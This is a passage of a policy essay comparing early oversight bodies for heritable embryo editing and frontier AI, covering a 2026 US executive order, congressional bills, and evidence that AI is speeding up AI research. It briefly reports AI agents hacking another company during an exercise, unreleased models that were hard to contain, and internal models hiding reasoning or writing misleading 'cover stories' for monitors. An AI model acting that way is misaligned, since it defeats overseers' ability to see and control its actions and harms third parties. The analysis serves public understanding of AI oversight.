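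Short tests tend to miss rare failures. Suppose one in a thousand attempts to trick a model gets past its safeguards. A team that makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding nothing wrong. If the model's users then make a million attempts, about a thousand will work.

A model can also change after testing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that a drug has a known formula, whereas an AI model's behavior depends on later training, what users type and which other systems it connects to. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that dangers increasingly come from several models working together, sharing memory and using each other's output. Testers who examine one model at a time would miss these dangers. She wants reviewers to look at whole systems and to check again when a developer makes an important change.

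The largest gap in review before release is internal deployment. By the time a company asks to give outsiders access, its staff may have used the model for months, including to build the next one. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a safety exercise, so a check on what OpenAI sells to customers would not have stopped them. A model that is never released never gets a release review. A strict review could widen this gap by giving companies another reason to keep their strongest models to themselves.

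### Executive Order 14409

American officials were already testing unreleased models before 2026. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with a Commerce Department office that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026, according to longform.social (2026).

That month President Trump refused to sign a draft order on reviewing frontier models. He cancelled an event with technology executives and told reporters that America was ahead of China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The draft would have asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 90 days of review. The version he signed on 2 June shortened the review to 30 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

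Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was working on was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together.

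The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, and the order sets no date for release to the public. Its definition also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. Developers may ask about models "under development", so officials could in principle see one before a company's staff use it widely, but companies don't have to ask that early. Trump did not specify what should happen if the tests went badly, and he added that nothing in that part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

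### Nineteen days offline

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology to tell Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says another company had apparently warned officials about a loophole that foreign adversaries might exploit to get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. They came back online on 1 July.

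The shutdown did not formally contradict the order. Trump's disclaimer applied only to the section on frontier models, and elsewhere he left agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export controls. But companies that had just read that they would not need permission now knew that officials could withdraw a model overnight. The universities, hospitals and banks that build on these models knew this too, and De Mooy notes that they had no published criteria for predicting a shutdown or judging when it might end.

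This episode also shows a limit of reviewing models before release. Both models were already available to the public when the other company reported the loophole. Government testers might have found it earlier, but the classified tests that Trump had ordered did not exist yet.

### OpenAI asks first

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 after showing the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to give everyone access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing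 System*.

The delay lasted 12 days, well under the 30 in the order. A brief staged release is a reasonable precaution, since partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get it. But the government never explained what it was looking for or what would have made it refuse. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She warns that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups may never get on such a list. Early access to a strong model is also commercially valuable, so officials who help choose the partners help decide which businesses get a head start.

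### A framework nobody can read

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official told reporters on 3 August that the administration's framework "was complete by the deadline". The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The next day officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

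This secrecy makes it harder for new companies to join. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry worries that firms outside the meeting may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is a large omission because anyone can download an open model's weights, and nobody can recall them once they are published.

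Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret. Developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might help an attacker. But this does not justify hiding the whole framework. De Mooy points out that the government published its thresholds for controlling encryption exports, such as key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. AI developers have no public equivalent of the questions that NIH published for gene therapy researchers in 1985.

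The public has learned less since the order than it might have before. De Mooy mentions reports that, days after Trump signed it, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders still did not know by mid-October which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

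Meanwhile, the White House was seeking safety commitments from AI companies. In September six companies signed an accord with four commitments but no deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Auditors inside a company could in principle examine internal deployment, which the June order hardly covers, but a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them just by signing a contract.

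### Is this licensing?

The administration describes the system as voluntary. According to IAPP, a White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". No law required OpenAI to get approval for GPT-5.6, so it could probably have released the model to everyone in June without waiting for an answer.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though it accepts that no single one does. The government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the piece on the framework's open questions, so the two should not count as independent support for the claim.

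His description fits the largest American companies fairly well, because they have a lot to lose from an export-control order and cannot know in advance what would provoke one. It does not fit developers of open models, or small companies that were not invited to the White House. For the largest companies, the system imposes the main burden of a licence without the usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline for an answer and a right to appeal against a refusal. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, likewise objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. By late June some in the industry wanted a return to the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

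Discretion of this kind is easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but argues that outsiders could not tell whether it was.

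De Mooy would keep the reviews but add rules. Officials would have a fixed period to review a model, after which the company could release it unless the officials invoked a specific legal power. They would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay, and give written reasons that the company could challenge. These rules would fit on a few pages, and the White House could have published them in August without revealing any of the tests.

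### Three bills in Congress

Congress had been trying to write a law of its own. The Great American AI Act would have required audits and security tests, but it would also have overridden many state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The same month, opponents blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board.

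By early December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act |
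|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Trahan has revised the July bill | The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December |
| Who does the checking | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
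| Release | Needs approval first | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

The MONITOR Act is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. They say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Its licences would cover release, whereas those in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also cover development. Companies might prefer the MONITOR Act to the present system, even though it would be formally stricter, if it set out clear criteria and a right of appeal.

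The FRONTIER Act takes a looser approach. Under the July version, as described by King of the Foundation for American Innovation, the government would license independent organisations to judge whether each very large developer had a safety framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed. These verifiers would therefore concentrate on the company's precautions rather than on each model. King likes this because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. The disadvantage is that verifiers could interpret "adequate" differently.

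In June, an early draft of that bill set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is under 1% of the roughly $140 million it might cost to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so a company could treat the fine as a minor expense. The industry group NetChoice objected more to the audits, which it feared would expose trade secrets. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined her revised version.

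### What the SAFE AI Act would add

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. This would largely close the gap that release review leaves, if the evaluators could tell when internal deployment began. The regulator would have to draw a line somewhere between a few researchers trying out a half-trained model, which is ordinary development, and ten thousand copies writing the company's software, which is clearly deployment.

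The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others. If OpenAI's agents hacked another company during an exercise, OpenAI might have to pay for the damage even if it had neither released the model nor intended the attack. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful with internal models that evaluators have not yet reviewed.

Its most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues take this to mean that it could ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without human direction. Reviewing a single finished model cannot deal with rapid progress, since each generation might pass its tests while the next arrived too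 quickly for anyone to examine.

Limits on inputs would be much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. Inspectors can count chips, and a rule that a company may at most double its computing power each year is fairly clear. A rule that its models may become at most twice as capable is not clear, because a model might improve from 40% to 80% on one test and barely change on another, and the company could choose the test that showed the least progress. But input limits, like computing thresholds, would weaken as algorithms improved, so CAISI would probably need both kinds, with input limits as the firm rule and capability tests as a warning.

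The draft bill would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power, almost as soon as it passed, to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, evaluators might not start work until September 2028. If dangerous new models arrived at random about once a year, there would be a 78% chance (1 − e^(−1.5)) of at least one arriving during those 18 months.

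The emergency power would help during those 18 months only if the Secretary knew about the danger. Until the evaluators arrived, warnings would have to come from developers, CAISI's voluntary tests or outsiders, as the warning about Anthropic's models did. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents and give CAISI access to their models from the first day, without waiting for the detailed standards.

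Any bill that has not passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, which should help all three proposals, but Trump could still veto a licensing law of the kind he disclaimed in June.

### Europe, California and Britain

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA. European officials can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, but the company does not need their approval to release one.

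California's SB 53 has the narrower purpose of making large developers explain themselves. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, a category that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found missing from a federal draft. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the state relies on the companies' own assessments and cannot veto a model. New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

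The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers give it access, and it has built up considerable expertise this way, but it cannot block a release. Its work depends on companies' goodwill and perhaps on the US government's, since nobody outside the American framework knows whether that framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments.

### Would a body with powers have done better?

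Supporters of setting up oversight bodies early can cite June 2026 as an example of a government that was not ready. Officials learned of a loophole in two models that might help foreign adversaries, and the tool they used to respond left every customer without those models for 19 days. A regulator with suitable powers could have ordered Anthropic to close the loophole or switch off the affected functions while other customers kept using the models, though it might still have chosen a complete shutdown.

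However, the United States already had a body in place. CAISI and its predecessor had been arranging tests with developers for almost two years. Existing agencies completed the framework less than four months after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, whereas the review and comment stages for an ordinary federal rule can take seven months to a year. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, which suggests that officials had working methods to build on. People who think existing offices and voluntary testing are enough can fairly point out that the government held back one powerful model, withdrew two others and restored them all within a month, without a new agency.

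The weak point in that argument is that when the administration was worried, it used export controls, which are mandatory, instead of relying on voluntary testing. Voluntary testing works while companies value the government's goodwill and agree with its findings. It has no procedure for serious disagreements, when the public most needs one.

Secrecy is weaker evidence for creating an oversight body early, because the administration had a finished framework in August and chose not to publish it. A body created years before would have answered to the same president, who could have told it to stop publishing, as he reportedly did with CAISI. A statute requiring publication would have made this harder, but CAISI has no such protection because it exists by a decision of the Commerce Secretary. The NIH committee also lacked a statute, and it lost its power to approve trials in much the same way.

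Legal powers would not be enough without staff. OpenAI has proposed mandatory testing by CAISI before release, but under its plan CAISI could not block a model, and a company could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that such a requirement is effective only if CAISI can keep pace with every release. Suppose six companies each release a model every two months, or 36 a year in total, and CAISI can complete one thorough review every two weeks, or 26 a year. Ten models a year would then reach the public before CAISI finished reviewing them. De Mooy's rule that a company may proceed when time runs out would have the same effect unless officials had grounds to use another power.

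The events of 2026 therefore support strengthening an existing office early more than founding a new one. In 2025, when CAISI already had agreements with two leading developers, Congress could have given it the power to demand access to a model, impose temporary conditions and publish its reasons, with a right of appeal to a court. Britain's Parliament did much the same when it let the HFEA license mitochondrial donation. CAISI's powers would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, because it could not otherwise count on seeing them.

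## Where does the comparison of timing fail?

Giving CAISI stronger powers would reform oversight that already exists, whereas supporters of a body for heritable editing want an institution that is ready before anyone can use the technology. Eight properties affect whether their argument also works for AI. Three of them, use, money and speed, determine whether a government still has time to set up a body early, and the other five determine what the body could do with that time.

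| Property | Heritable editing | Frontier AI | Does the case for an early body carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use | Three known children, no lawful market | Products in daily use | Not to existing models |
| Money that depends on it | Tens of millions of dollars in start-ups | Over $3 trillion in spending commitments | Weakly, because strong interests already exist |
| Speed against set-up time | Eleven years of embryo editing, still unsafe | Large gains within 18 months | Only if set-up is very fast |
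| One act to control | Transferring the embryo | Training, internal use and release | Partly |
| Licensed practitioners | Doctors, and clinics in some countries | None | No, though there are few companies to watch |
| Narrow purpose | At first, avoiding serious disease | Almost any intellectual work | Poorly |
| Moving abroad | Easy for patients and clinics | Hard for data centres, easy for weights and know-how | Yes, with a firmer hold on domestic companies |
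| Stopping harm once begun | Impossible for the child, but slow to spread | Possible for a hosted model, not for published weights | Yes |

### Use and money

The only known children born from edited embryos are the three from He Jiankui's experiments, so a government can prohibit the procedure without taking it away from people who rely on it. People already rely on existing AI models, and a regulator would have to consider them from its first day, as the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models showed.

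But people depend on AI less than its fame suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. In most workplaces, AI is more like the mobile phone in 1990, when Wansley thinks a government could still have restricted it, than the mobile phone today.

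Investors have moved much faster than users. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years, by Bloomberg's count (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) divides the total into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Meta alone has committed over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that have not started, the longest of which run for 30 years. Preventive, the embryo-editing company, had raised about one hundred-thousandth as much as the five companies have promised.

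That ratio exaggerates the difference. The $3 trillion includes some consumer hardware and licences for films and other content, and many of the payments are decades away. Also, if a regulator refused to license a training run, the company could use the same chips to serve its existing models and would still pay rent on the data centre. A long halt to new models would be more expensive, because companies have signed these contracts expecting to sell better models than they have now. Oracle, for example, is spending more cash than it brings in and does not expect that to change until 2028.

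Spending commitments are also growing quickly. In July, 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* put Alphabet's at $902 billion and Meta's at nearly $700 billion. By the end of October, each company had added about $100 billion. AI companies now gain substantial new reasons to resist a pause every three months, whereas cities took decades to become dependent on the car.

### Speed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its small team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 people. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing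 power is not the reason. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The figure of two is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. One reason to trust the finding anyway is that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

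When AI development speeds up, companies make more progress during any delay in setting up a regulator. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect 18 months after it passed. At double speed, a company would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in 36. The equivalent is about 20 months on METR's lowest estimate and about 52 on its highest.

METR rates AI models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The newsletter Understanding AI gives lengths of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This length used to double every seven months. A forum post called *METR Time Horizons* calculates that it has doubled about every three and a half months for more recent models.

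Suppose a government had decided in February 2026 to create an AI regulator and opened it 18 months later. Its founders would have planned for models that could complete 12-hour tasks. The first models its staff tested could complete tasks of about 71 hours at the slower rate of growth, or almost two working weeks, and 424 hours at the faster rate, or more than ten working weeks. The measure covers only coding, on which AI companies concentrate, so other abilities may grow more slowly. Still, the regulator would probably need to replace tests and rules written for the earlier models before it had used them.

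Heritable editing has developed more slowly. Eleven years after the first reports of edited human embryos, it is still unsafe, so a government could have spent four years setting up an oversight body and still had it ready before the technology was. An embryologist who joined that body in 2020 would also have recognised the field's problems in 2026, since mosaic embryos and lost chromosomes were already known when they joined.

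Better forecasts could make up for a slow start, but forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. When Todd scored predictions covering 18 months of progress, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd says that an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

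Short-range forecasts have been better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts on most of the other tests were also fairly close, but the median for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters because hacking is the ability that led the American government to start reviewing models in 2026. A one-year forecast is also of limited use to a legislature that needs more than a year to create an agency.

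Forecasts for xenotransplantation erred in the opposite direction. Experts expected pig organs decades too soon, and UKXIRA spent its whole existence waiting for them. Two fields are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest different risks. If a government relies on biologists' forecasts, it may pay for an oversight body that has nothing to do. The risk of relying on AI forecasts is that the government may need an oversight body before it has set one up.

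### What a regulator can get hold of

A statute can easily define the transfer of an edited embryo to a womb, but the transfer is hard to observe because it takes a few minutes in a private room and an edited embryo looks like any other. Large data centres are visible from the road, but nobody outside can tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

AI also has no single act that corresponds to the transfer. The nearest equivalent has been release, because that was when most people first encountered a model, but this may be changing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or even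 impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others whether to train new ones at all.

Anonymous employees may exaggerate, and some may hope to influence their employers. But the Hugging Face attack, which unreleased models carried out, is public evidence of the same problem. If companies kept their best models to themselves, a regulator that controlled only release would not inspect those models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An AI regulator modelled on one for heritable editing would therefore need to work inside the companies, whereas an embryo regulator can do a good deal by controlling clinical use.

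The two fields also differ in how much control a regulator would have over the people doing the work. A fertility doctor can lose their medical licence, and in Britain the clinic needs a licence too. A new body for heritable editing could use these sanctions as soon as it opened, before writing detailed rules of its own. AI researchers need no licence and answer to no professional council. Many of those who spoke to Mills are worried, and some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, but they have no professional duty like a doctor's to report what they see. An AI regulator would have to rely on its power over companies, which is less of a handicap than it would be in medicine because so few companies can train the largest models.

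A bigger difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess. A committee considering an edit for beta-thalassaemia can ask whether the edit restores the normal gene and what else it changes, but a regulator deciding on a training run has no equivalent question. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, while unreleased OpenAI models broke into another company. The regulator cannot approve a training run for mathematics alone, because better reasoning also helps with hacking. Parson's worry about technologies that nobody can define well fully applies here.

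AI companies might themselves narrow the purposes for which they sell their models. Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models in-house and sell access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. A regulator could judge a product for chemists somewhat as it judges a medicine. But the regulator would still have to deal with the general model behind the product, which the company's own staff could use for anything.

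### Borders and reversals

A national body would have more control over AI companies than over embryo editing in one respect. Editing an embryo takes a microscope, some injecting equipment and a skilled embryologist, so a couple can travel to a country where these are available. A company that has signed a 30-year lease on a data centre cannot move the building abroad. An early AI regulator could therefore be fairly sure that the companies it was created to supervise would still be in the country when it began work.

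But the work can continue abroad even if no one relocates. Chinese companies already train strong models, and methods are easier to move across borders than buildings. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, a public body that published its findings on how AI speeds up research might help companies it could not regulate. Embryologists publish their methods anyway, so a committee on genome editing could discuss nearly everything in public. An AI body would have to keep secrets, which would leave the public with less to judge it by.

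The argument that a regulator should come before the first use is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. Heritable editing fits, since a doctor cannot remove a mistake from every cell of a living child. But the mistake would spread slowly. Suppose 20 edited children each carry the same unwanted change in one copy of a gene, and every carrier has two children with a non-carrier. On average half of the children inherit the change, so each generation would have about 20 carriers. The harm to those families could be terrible, but a regulator that noticed it would have decades to prevent new cases.

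With AI, reversing a decision can be very easy or impossible. Anthropic could restore the models it had taken offline, but nobody can recall published weights or undo a break-in by switching off the model that did it. Damage can also spread far faster than a gene, because every copy of a model has the same flaws and millions of people may use it on the first day. The case for acting before first use is therefore at least as strong for some AI models as for embryos. However, an AI regulator is less likely to be ready and cannot always tell which use was the first.

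### Capabilities that nobody has reached

Most of these failures concern AI as it is now. Someone who favours an early body could reply that "AI" is too broad a category. Hospitals already use somatic editing, which relies on the same tools as heritable editing, but nobody would treat that as a reason not to set up a body for heritable editing. A government could likewise treat each dangerous capability that models still lack as a separate technology and prepare for it.

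A model that could reliably fool everyone assigned to watch it is not yet a product, and no hospital or bank has built its services around one, so a government could forbid it without taking anything from the public. One researcher told Mills that if companies go on making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". An oversight body could use the time before that happens to work out how to test for this ability and who would have the authority to stop a training run.

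The industry's position is also less settled than $3 trillion of commitments suggest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development, and Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Anthropic says it delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. For now, these statements give a government a chance to regulate that the makers of cars and phones never offered. It should not rely on them for long, because companies often support rules in general and then fight particular ones.

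One weakness of this reply is that early warning signs of a capability may appear long before the capability itself, with no obvious line between them. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. An official who wanted to act before models could deceive their monitors would have to explain why these incidents did not already show that ability.

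The other weakness is that investors can have a stake in something that does not yet exist. Technology companies have signed 30-year leases for data centres, partly because they expect to fill them with models that can do much more than today's. Nobody has signed such a lease for a clinic for edited embryos. Lenders, landlords and shareholders may already have a large stake in an AI capability nobody has reached, even though the public has none yet.

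### Automated AI research as a test

The SAFE AI Act draft might let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research, in which models choose, run and interpret the experiments themselves. Companies have not yet automated research to this degree, but they are moving towards it. If the argument for setting up oversight bodies before a technology is feasible works for any future AI capability, it should work for this one.

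The comparison works in some ways. The public does not use automated research, so a ban would not take a product away from consumers. Only a few companies could attempt it. A threshold also makes sense, as it does with embryo transfer, because at some point people either direct the research or they do not.

That point is easy to obscure in practice. An engineer who approves 500 experiments in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. The engineer is formally in charge, but the models decide nearly everything. A regulator would need to examine how often the engineer refuses, and whether anyone could explain an experiment afterwards without asking the model.

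Commercial interests have also formed earlier in AI than they would in germline editing. An AI company benefits from every step towards automation, whereas a clinic gains nothing from editing that half works, because nobody wants to transfer a mosaic embryo. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the benefit to AI companies already is. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment and saw only the public version.

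Her calculation starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both computing power and better methods. Write the yearly growth from computing power as c and the growth from better methods as s, so that total progress is c + s. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, the growth from methods has to rise to some multiple k of its old rate:

c + ks = 2(c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

If computing power used to contribute between half as much as methods and just as much, k is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

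Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if only the researchers speed up, discoveries speed up by less. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which makes the rate of discovery grow with the square root of labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same chips, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. Since the easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace, she raises her rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff, in informal reports, put the figure at about 12.

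These are guesses built on a simple model, and Cotra says that much higher or lower values are plausible. Even at a factor of 4, a company that had to give up the tools would lose most of its researchers' effective working time while its rivals kept theirs, so it would strongly resist a ban even though full automation does not exist yet. Total progress also seems to be a late signal, since in this calculation it has only doubled while the work behind it has changed much more. An office that wants early warning should track who or what is doing the research as well as how fast the models improve.

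Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard the judgement can be. The company meets one of the policy's thresholds if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, reading METR's assessment, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

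All these people were discussing one company, which had written the policy itself and given outsiders unusual access. A government body would have to assess several companies, some less cooperative, and defend its conclusions in court.

The time available is short. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. Cotra goes further and says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both projections could easily be wrong, for example if ideas or chips run short. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. If Todd's dates are right, evaluators who started work under the SAFE draft in September 2028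 would start about nine months after research had neared full automation.

The argument for an early body therefore applies to automated research, but preparation can no longer be as slow as heritable editing allowed. A government would have to start with something it could do in weeks. METR's assessment shows that this is possible, since a small team produced it in 11 weeks without legal powers. Mowshowitz also backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would get the redacted evidence to legislators without a new institution. Neither step would stop a company from automating its research, but both would let the government find out how close the company was, which it now learns only if the company agrees.

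### Less time for heritable editing

Heritable editing may not remain a distant technology. Progress has been slow on average, but a single result could remove a major obstacle. If the Columbia team or another group shows that injecting the editor a few hours earlier produces uniform embryos, most of the trouble with mosaics might disappear within a year. The large deletions would remain, but companies looking for a safe method are paying people to work on both problems.

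After such a result, a child could be born less than a year after a clinic decided to try, because a cycle of IVF takes a few weeks and a pregnancy nine months. If the next warning came six months ahead, instead of the three years before He Jiankui's announcement, a country that only then began to set up an oversight body, and took four years to do it, would leave the technology unsupervised for three and a half years.

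Private clinics also make embryo transfer harder to control than it looks in the table. Laboratories routinely freeze and ship embryos, so a company might edit them in a country that allows the research and send them to a clinic in one with no rule against transferring them. Neither government would see the whole procedure. A market for edited embryos could open before the science was ready, as has already happened with mitochondrial replacement as a fertility treatment.

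A legislature that waits for a convincing laboratory result may have about as much time to prepare for embryo editing as Congress has for automated AI research. It would face much weaker opposition, because embryo editing has a few start-ups behind it and no trillion-dollar contracts. Opposition would grow once clinics had paying customers and parents could appear on television with their healthy children.

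## How can a body stay independent and adapt when the timing is wrong?

A country that sets up an oversight body before clinics have paying customers avoids much of that opposition. But the body may have to survive several changes of government with little work to show for its budget. Ministers who dislike it can close it, or attract less attention by keeping it open but powerless.

### Six parts of independence

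A body can lose any one of these and still look independent.

| Part | How a government can weaken it | How an industry can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
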